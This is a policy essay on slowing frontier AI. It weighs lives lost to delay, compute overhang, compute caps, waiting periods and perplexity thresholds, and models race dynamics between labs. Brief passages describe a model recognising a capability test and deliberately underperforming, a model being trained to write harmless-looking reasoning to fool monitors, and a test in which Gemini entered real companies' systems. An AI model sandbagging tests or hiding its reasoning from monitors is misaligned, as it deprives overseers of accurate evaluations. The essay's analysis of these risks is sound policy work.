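Many objections to slowing AI rest on the risk that less careful developers will overtake careful ones that slow down. But some people would oppose a slowdown even if every developer and government took part and nobody cheated. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the US should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount", according to Faisal's (2026) *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

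### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If AI systems could do the work of medical researchers, faster and in far greater numbers, cures would come sooner. With each year of delay, more people would die before those cures arrived. Faster economic growth would save lives too, since richer countries can afford cleaner water and better hospitals.

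Supporters of a slowdown accept much of this. Amodei thinks AI could cure "most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, but he still says it is reckless to build it too fast.

Some of AI's medical benefits don't depend on frontier models. *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), a Townhall column, warns that holding back medical AI would harm patients. It counts 1,614 medical devices with AI that US regulators have authorised, and cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save $200–360 billion a year in healthcare. But neither the 2023 letter nor Amodei's essay would stop a hospital from using software that flags a tumour, and the MIRI team would explicitly exempt AI built for a single application. The column's stronger point is that researchers already use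 general-purpose frontier models to look for antibiotics. A slowdown would delay the successors to those models, and nobody knows how much medicine depends on them.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths. A one-year delay then costs 31 million lives. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8.2 billion, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by

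31 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0038,

or about 0.4 percentage points. If a year of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 9.5%, the delay would save more people than it killed, on average. If it cut the risk from 10% to 9.8%, it would not.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Lives lost to delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay, AI would prevent half of deaths | 31 million | 0.4 points |
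| One-year delay, AI would prevent all deaths | 62 million | 0.8 points |
| One-year delay, AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million | 0.08 points |
| Twenty-year delay, AI would prevent half of deaths | 620 million | 7.6 points |
| One-year delay, half of deaths, counting 130 billion future people | 31 million | 0.02 points |

Half is probably too high for the first years after advanced AI arrives. Drugs need trials and factories however quickly they are designed, and many people die today of diseases that doctors already know how to cure. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a one-year delay makes every later benefit arrive a year later. If the benefits build up over two decades, the total loss is still a full year of the eventual benefit, spread over those decades. The loss is smaller if ordinary medicine would have found the same cures in the meantime.

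The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If a cure would give them ten more years on average, while extinction would take forty years from the average person, then the break-even cut falls to about 0.1 points when we count years instead of lives. If AI would also end ageing, people who die during the slowdown and people killed by extinction would both lose centuries, and the figure returns to about 0.4.

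I find the row for twenty years the most instructive.

The MIRI team calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and is prepared to halt for decades. If the risk is 10%, a twenty-year halt has to remove about three-quarters of it to break even. A thirty-year halt would have to cut the risk by 11 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk. Amodei's extra year or two would have to cut it by less than one point. So someone who counts only people alive today can consistently support a short delay and oppose a long one. To justify a halt of decades, they would have to think the risk is well above 10%, think AI would prevent far fewer deaths than assumed here, or count people who are not yet born.

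Counting future people changes the result more than anything else. If extinction also prevented 130 million births a year for the next thousand years, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. But a nuclear war or engineered pandemic during the delay could also threaten future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of deploying AI. In the model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than that year's risk of some other catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

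A delay that makes nobody safer has no such defence. The 31 million deaths buy nothing, however many future people are at stake.

Developing AI at full speed might also delay it. John Thornhill, in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), warns that a disaster could set off a public backlash and an overreaction by regulators. If racing ahead carried a 10% chance of a disaster that set the technology back ten years, the expected delay would be one year, the same as in the calculation above. Thornhill's prediction is plausible, but nobody can say how the public would react to such a disaster.

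### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Many people compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He looks only at the interests of people who are alive now, and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

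(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and even the MIRI team wants to lift its halt eventually. It also depends on the assumption that a small chance of a 1,400-year life is worth 40 fairly certain years, a trade most people would refuse.

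Bostrom's next model is more useful because it allows waiting. He assumes that safety work shrinks the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date, people should wait until the risk of extinction has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, that takes eight months. Starting from 50%, it takes a little over nine years. If safety work shrinks the risk by only 1% a year, a 20% risk is not worth waiting out at all, because too many people would die in the meantime.

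These delays are short partly because Bostrom simplifies by assuming that 1 in 40 people die each year. That would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. He chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die late in life, so fewer would die during a short delay than his model implies. With the actual death rate, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to roughly a decade. The correction matters less in his later models, which add impatience and a better quality of life after superintelligence, because both give people a reason to hurry even if they are in no danger of dying soon.

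Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects the risk to fall fastest in the first months after a system with AGI-level abilities exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He recommends moving quickly until then and being ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In some of his scenarios, people should speed up development now to reach that period sooner.

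The MIRI team answers that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a developer that plans to stop at the last safe moment may train a dangerous model before it stops. After that, governments would have to control how people run the model as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive measures. Bostrom's plan works if a dangerous system stays contained while researchers study it, and the attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt that it would.

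His calculation also obscures a conflict between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable. But nobody can launch it only for those who accept the risk. Binder also worries that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should.

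*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls its position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he belongs to an age group with more reason than most to hurry. A LessWrong commenter objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and expected people to quote the surgery metaphor as if it settled policy. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, and was examining one part of a more complicated ethical view. That seems fair, as he also says in the paper that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves. The models do show that advice to wait until AI is safe is incomplete unless someone specifies how safe it must be and how many deaths during the wait are acceptable.

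### Compute overhang

A halt might also make AI development more dangerous once it resumes. If developers stop training larger models but factories keep making chips, computing power builds up that nobody is using for training. When the halt ends, a developer can use all of it at once. This build-up is called compute overhang.

Suppose usable training compute grows fivefold a year and keeps growing at that rate through a two-year halt. When the halt ends, a developer can train a model with 5 × 5 = 25 times as much compute as the largest model before the halt. Without the halt, developers would have trained a model with 5 times as much compute after one year, and people would have had a year to find out what it could do before anyone trained one with 25 times as much.

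Better methods can accumulate in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If researchers continued at that rate during the halt, their methods would be nine times as efficient by the end, and the first new model would have 25 × 9 = 225 times the effective compute of the last one before the halt.

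These figures make the halt sound worse than it is. Without it, developers would have reached the same 225-fold increase by the same date, and probably sooner, because the models in between would have helped them. The halt doesn't lead to a more capable model than continuing at full speed would have, but it removes those intermediate models and the chance to learn from their failures. It also gives safety researchers two more years. Overhang is a serious objection only if researchers learn mostly from new models and can't make good progress with the ones they already have.

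A halt would also probably slow the fivefold annual growth. Companies buy many of their chips to train better models, and would have less reason to buy them during a halt. If growth fell to a doubling each year, the first training run after a two-year halt would be 4 times as large instead of 25 times. Investors seem to take this possibility seriously. *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that several large AI stocks fell by 4–8% after Amodei called for a slower pace. But it also quotes Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, who expects demand to stay "very strong" as companies use more chips to run products and fewer to train models. Tan has an interest in saying so, but he may well be right. If so, companies could switch those chips to training a new model as soon as the halt ended.

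Governments could also cap chip production, which would stop the build-up directly. The MIRI team's plan would instead track new chips and monitor how their owners use them, but still let them run existing models, so a large stock could remain when the halt ended. The plan does address the overhang in methods, because it restricts research.

A gradual exit from the halt would help more. If governments then let the largest permitted training run grow fivefold a year, the intermediate models would still appear, two years later than they otherwise would have. Pacing also avoids most of the problem, because developers keep training somewhat larger models throughout. But a gradual exit requires controls that outlast the halt, and if those controls collapse suddenly, nothing prevents the 25-fold jump.

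### Is the danger real enough to justify the cost?

Andrew Ng, who helped to start the research group Google Brain, rejects fear of extinction as a reason for slowing down. In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he described asking people who had this fear how extinction would happen. They mentioned bioweapons, or an AI that wiped people out inadvertently, as people have done to other species. He found these arguments frustratingly vague and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He also argued that the fear was doing harm. Some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction, and lobbyists were using the fear to argue for licences that would hurt open-source developers.

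Ng still held this view in September 2026, when he called the fear of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. He accepts that AI carries risks, including in cybersecurity, but considers them practical engineering problems.

Ng's objection makes the break-even sum hard to use, because the sum depends on how much a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction, which nobody has measured. A supporter of delay can always assume half a percentage point and conclude that the delay is worthwhile. But nobody has measured how many deaths advanced AI would prevent either, so the same doubt applies to the case for hurrying. The break-even threshold is also low, at 0.4 percentage points. To reject a one-year delay on these numbers, Ng would have to be confident that a year of safety work would hardly change the risk, not just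 that extinction is unlikely.

The attack on Hugging Face has also made the dangers less vague than they were when he wrote his letter. It was far less serious than extinction, and Ng could fairly call it an engineering failure. Google reported a milder incident, in which its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test but stopped each time it identified them as real. Someone who agrees with Ng could see this as evidence that ordinary engineering is working.

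Huang makes a similar argument. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes him as saying that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one", and that companies can move fast and pause when a system isn't safe. Engineers handle most products this way, and it would avoid a general slowdown. But engineers would have to know when a system is unsafe, and the testers of GPT-6 Astra could not tell. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely.

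Zuckerberg believes that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage it causes, but less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the owners can't lose more than that. It doesn't work at all if no one survives to sue.

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, says "the genie's out of the bottle", because existing models can already behave dangerously. A slowdown would not remove those models, and it would delay more advanced ones that might help defend against them. The MIRI team doubts that better defences would be enough, since some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much easier to use than to stop. Kurtz's point is a good reason to keep working on defence during a slowdown, and existing models could help with that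 work.

### Controls that might never end

A slowdown that everyone joins needs someone to enforce it. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could make the world more totalitarian, and that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. If advanced AI would have cured most diseases, a permanent ban would give up those cures, and people who care about future generations would have the most to regret.

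He describes two ways this could happen without anyone planning it. People tend to dread an immediate risk far more than a distant one, like a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and then balks at the edge, so each time a launch date arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. By then, others with their own reasons to wait have replaced them.

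Competition would normally prevent a permanent ban, because someone would go ahead with development. Full participation removes the fear of losing to rivals, so it makes a permanent ban more likely. If an international halt bound every country, none could continue development and show that the halt had become unnecessary.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They also admit that a government with powers to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers could abuse them. They would limit this danger by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and requiring transparency. They point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what people publish about nuclear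 weapons.

They mainly reply that carrying on would be worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and would concentrate power as they expect. Someone who doubts either claim would be accepting definite new surveillance to prevent a speculative dictatorship. They also compare their agreement with an unrestrained race, which doesn't show that it is safer than a milder slowdown that needs fewer powers.

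A slowdown could also give the leading AI labs more power. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that the labs negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. The investor Steve Eisman thinks the labs are manufacturing a crisis to get regulation that protects them from competitors. Outsiders can't determine the labs' motives, and Nvidia has its own commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown. But Dorsey's objection doesn't depend on motive, because even limits proposed in good faith would help the current leaders if they stopped newcomers from catching up. It therefore matters that someone other than the leaders sets the limits.

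Bostrom adds that a pause might exempt national security work. Development would then move from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. An exemption could also make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI. Full participation doesn't prevent these problems if every government gives itself the same exemption.

An expiry date would be the simplest protection against a permanent ban. The halt would end unless governments renewed it, so those who wanted to extend it would have to make their case again. The MIRI team prefers conditions to a date, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. It suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods work, among other requirements. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment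 and the concentration of power. These are sensible conditions for building superintelligence, but each new one gives someone another reason to say it is too soon. With a fixed date, the halt could instead end while the danger remained.

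## What a slowdown would limit

Anyone designing a slowdown has to decide what it limits, what triggers the limit, and when it ends. MIRI's draft agreement limits the size of training runs. Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes limits on using a new model to build the next one, and on models whose capabilities outgrow their safeguards. Later that day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a series of capability limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

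| Design | What it limits | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute caps (MIRI) | Training runs | Total training compute above a set number | Evidence that developers can build superintelligence safely |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Using a new model to build its successors | A model much more capable than earlier ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Training and deployment | A model that reaches a set level of capability | Safety and security measures that match that level |
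| Capability tiers (OpenAI) | Progress to the next level | A score for predicting text, along with other tests | Proof of adequate safeguards |

### Caps on training compute

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 17 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

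The prohibition starts at a low level of training compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither is near the frontier any more, but a developer who trained a similar model from scratch would break the agreement. The MIRI team chose a low number because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and the team thinks too high a cap would do far more harm than one that is too low. Governments could change both thresholds during negotiations or afterwards.

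A cap on training compute would have to keep falling as methods improved. The MIRI team cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months of progress, and one as capable as gpt-oss-120B after about 18. To keep pace, the cap would have to fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. The MIRI team thinks runs below that level don't need monitoring today.

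A cap as low as 10²² FLOP would be very hard to enforce. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia data-centre chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²². Anyone with this legal, unmonitored hardware, which costs about $500,000, could therefore break the lower cap. The MIRI team would also restrict research, to slow the development of better methods. The team believes its agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concedes that new methods could weaken it.

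The idea of a global cap is older than MIRI's agreement. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. They also proposed emergency response plans and negotiations to set up an international agency to enforce the treaty. The MIRI team's main additions are specific numbers for 2025 and a band of smaller runs that need approval. The band matters because a developer that stays just under a simple cap doesn't have to tell anyone what it is training.

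### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

A cap on training does not by itself stop a developer from putting its existing models to work on AI research. Amodei's November essay would limit this directly. He wants a US law with five parts, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises in some detail:

1. Frontier companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before its release.
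2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as loss of control, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to advance later frontier models.
5. Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

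The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without any human involvement. Amodei does not object to AI assisting with research. The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. During that time the company could still use the model for safety work.

Reports also mention a 14-day wait, which is Anthropic's own practice, whereas the 60 to 90 days are a proposed legal rule that no company has to follow yet. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic will adopt a short wait "as an experiment". For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to improve the capabilities of future models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic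 will still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic could also drop it, since the commitment is not permanent.

Häggström finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days.

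Even that overstates the delay, because the developer's older models keep doing research during the wait. If a new model makes research f times as fast as the previous one did, then a wait of W days costs the developer

W × (1 − 1/f)

days of progress. With f = 1.2, a 14-day wait costs a little over two days. With f = 2, it costs seven. Over six generations, the total delay in days would be:

| Length of each wait | f = 1.2 | f = 2 | Upper limit (very large f) |
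|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 42 | 84 |
| 60 days | 60 | 180 | 360 |
| 90 days | 90 | 270 | 540 |

Amodei hoped in September that pacing would add a year or two. Anthropic's own wait would add at most twelve weeks over six generations. The proposed law would add six to nine months if each model doubled the speed of research, and would reach a year only if the speedups were much larger or the agency extended the waits. These totals assume that each wait ends before the next model is ready, but Anthropic has recently been finishing models more often than every 90 days. At that pace, several waits would overlap and its researchers might be working with a model two generations old, which would slow them down more than the table shows.

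Still, the formula shows that the wait holds a developer back only a little when models improve gradually and a lot when they improve in leaps. That is an attractive feature, because people most need time to study models when they improve in leaps. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Häggström's criticism seems right about the size of Anthropic's first step, but it is weaker against the proposed law, because an agency could make the wait much longer.

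### Thresholds for what a model can do

For the last part of his proposed law, Amodei considers two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could limit how much computing power companies use to improve capabilities, or it could block models that reach a given capability without adequate safety measures. UA.News reports that he prefers the second option. Unlike a limit on computing power, this rule would not weaken as AI methods improved.

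Regulators would need a reliable way to measure capability, though. Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no specific values. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but hasn't named a concrete metric. Anthropic has its own threshold for faster AI research, but neither the company nor METR could be sure whether its models had passed it.

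OpenAI's proposal also uses successive capability levels, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards for each level before moving past it. To pass the first level, the developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Altman and Brockman would also limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because they fear people could still lose control of it. Altman would let the limit rise as people become more capable and more confident in safety measures, and he thinks society will have to decide where to set it. He calls this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

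Most of those details are missing. Altman and Brockman don't say what it would mean for a system to be, for example, twice as smart as a person. As UA.News points out, they also don't say what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's law would be harder to ignore because a regulator could block a model. But he leaves the thresholds to that regulator, while OpenAI has at least suggested a way to measure them.

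### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI wants to set its levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model text that it has not seen in training and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithm of these probabilities over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

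A lower score is better. A perfect predictor would assign a probability of 1 to every correct token and score zero. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 37%, and a score of 0.69 means about 50%.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what AI models can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly bring out abilities the model already has. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. At about 0.76, its models began to solve open mathematics problems it had been giving them for more than a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki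 expects more such capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Pachocki wants a limit because of that uncertainty. He proposes that developers agree on a score they will not pass until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit and what they must achieve before passing it. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

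One advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when a better method lets a developer train a better predictor with the same number of operations. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes prefers perplexity for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right metric for pacing. Developers can also track perplexity during training, and can often predict it from smaller runs, so they could stop a run before it reached the limit. Many capability tests, by contrast, only work on a finished model.

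OpenAI's Pachocki, who proposed perplexity as an AI safety metric, lists several problems with it. Laboratories use different test sets and training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports. OpenAI's test set comes from its internal code, which it can't simply give to every rival.

Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently, which can distort comparisons of loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200 over 1,000 bytes. If one developer's software divides the passage into 250 tokens, its model scores 200 / 250 = 0.8. If the other's divides it into 200 longer tokens, its model scores 200 / 200 = 1.0 and looks much weaker. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes would give both models the same score, 0.2. Mustafa Suleyman,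 who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested comparing laboratories' models with this kind of measure. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because it divides text the same way and OpenAI let it use the same test set.

Agreeing on a test set and a unit would solve much of this. A harder problem is that perplexity only measures pretraining. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In those years OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, which made them far more capable. Some of the apparent lack of progress may come from a change in how OpenAI divides text, but a limit just below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed nearly all of the improvement. Perplexity therefore seems useful as a warning sign but dangerous to rely on alone, and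 OpenAI does propose using it alongside other evaluations.

### One model under every design

Suppose the industry has agreed not to go below a score of 0.75 on OpenAI's test set, and a developer finds a much better way to do reinforcement learning. The developer uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain a model and 3 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning, a total of 8 × 10²³, which is below MIRI's prohibited level. The model is mediocre at predicting text, scoring 0.85 on the test set, but it can do most of the developer's AI research while people choose the general direction.

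A simple cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would not stop this model. The MIRI agreement would at least require the developer to get approval and accept monitoring, because the run is above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors who only counted operations would approve the run, but if they also tested its capabilities, they might discover the danger before the developer used the model widely. The agreement's limits on research, which are a different kind of control, could stop the developer from finding the new method.

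Developers could get around the cap by making a training run look smaller than it is. They could use an existing large model to write and grade the new model's training data, and count only the operations used to train the new model. Or they could train several specialised models, each below the cap, and have them work together. Regulators would need accounting rules for both cases, and the rule about generated data would be hard to write because developers also use their models to produce text for ordinary purposes.

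Amodei's waiting period would apply to the imagined model if regulators judged it much more capable than its predecessors. The developer could not use the model to advance its next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, even with people choosing the direction. Anthropic's own rule would delay that use by only 14 days. Unless regulators extended Amodei's waiting period, the developer could automate most of its research once it ended. The wait is therefore useful mainly because it gives people time to find out that they need a stronger measure.

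A developer could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several smaller ones, none of which counted as "much more capable" than the last. If the wait started when training ended, the developer could use an unfinished version for research while training continued. The exception for safety work is another weakness, because a better way to score a model's answers can make the model more honest but also better at mathematics, and the same researchers might work on both honesty and mathematics. Only someone inside the company could notice that a safety project was mostly improving capabilities.

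Capability thresholds come closest to stopping the imagined model, since its danger comes from its ability to do AI research. Amodei's regulator could block its internal use until the developer had adequate safeguards. But regulators would have to set a threshold for research ability and test for it well. Most tests could detect the problem only after the developer had trained the model. The developer could test the model carelessly, or without the tools it uses in its daily work, and report a low score. The model could also recognise the test and deliberately do badly.

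The written reports that Amodei's law would require could also become a formality. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in addition to its own safety policy. In his view, this shows that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. He still supports mandatory reports and audits, but wants to know what would give them force.

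OpenAI's perplexity limit would not restrict the model, because 0.85 is on the permitted side of 0.75. The other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal might flag it, and the developer would then have to show that people could monitor the model before going further. A developer close to the limit could stay on the permitted side by using longer tokens or by excluding text like the test's from its training data. If regulators judged monitorability from the model's written reasoning, the developer might train the model to write reasoning that looked harmless.

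The result also depends on who trains the model. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the final training run would cost about $670,000. A small company could afford that, although finding the new method might cost much more. Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier and exempt smaller ones, so regulators might not know that the law applied to this company until someone had tested its model. MIRI's agreement would cover the run from the start, whatever the company's size.

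This suggests combining the two approaches. A regulator could use training compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to block. Every developer that trained a model above 10²² FLOP would have to let someone test it for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research. That would be a heavy burden, because many universities and small companies have the 16 chips needed to reach 10²² FLOP in a week. A higher threshold, such as 10²³ FLOP, would spare most of them and still cover the imagined model, but regulators would have to lower it as methods improved.

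## Why developers rarely slow down alone

A frontier developer could slow down without a law or treaty, for example by cancelling its next training run. But *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI lab employees signed, says that no lab could risk slowing down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not holding back, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. Whether the comparison holds depends on how dangerous the race is and how bad losing it would be.

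### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or slow down. If only one races, it wins and gets 100, while the other gets 10. If they make the same choice, they tie and get 50 each. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, and higher if either races. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

The table gives the first developer's expected payoff for two levels of risk.

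| Choices | 20% risk if anyone races | 60% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| It races, its rival slows down | 80 | 40 |
| It slows down, its rival races | 8 | 4 |
| Both race | 40 | 20 |

With a 20% risk, each developer expects more from racing whatever its rival does (80 rather than 47.5 if the rival slows down, and 40 rather than 8 if the rival races). Both therefore race and expect 40 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both slowed down. Promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

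With a 60% risk, a developer does better by slowing down if its rival slows down (a payoff of 47.5 against 40), but by racing if its rival races (20 against 4). With these payoffs, it should slow down if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will too. If the risk were 80%, it would need only 23% confidence.

The game changes from the first kind to the second when the risk passes 52.5%, so convincing developers that AI is more dangerous than they think can help, but only if both are convinced. If one developer believes the risk is 60% and the other believes it is 20%, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too.

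In the game, a developer whose rival is sure to race does better by racing too, as long as catastrophe isn't certain. Slowing down wouldn't spare it from a catastrophe, and a second racer is assumed to add no danger. If joining the race instead raised the risk from 60% to 95%, the payoff would be 2.5 for racing and 4 for slowing down, so a careful developer would stay out.

Developers also tend to think that they would be safer winners than their rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. That follows from the estimates, but a rival can make the same calculation about itself, and then both would race even though at least one of them would be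 wrong.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In the two-developer game, the rivals are equals. *Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race in which some teams are ahead of others. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its s is the probability that this goes well.

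A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

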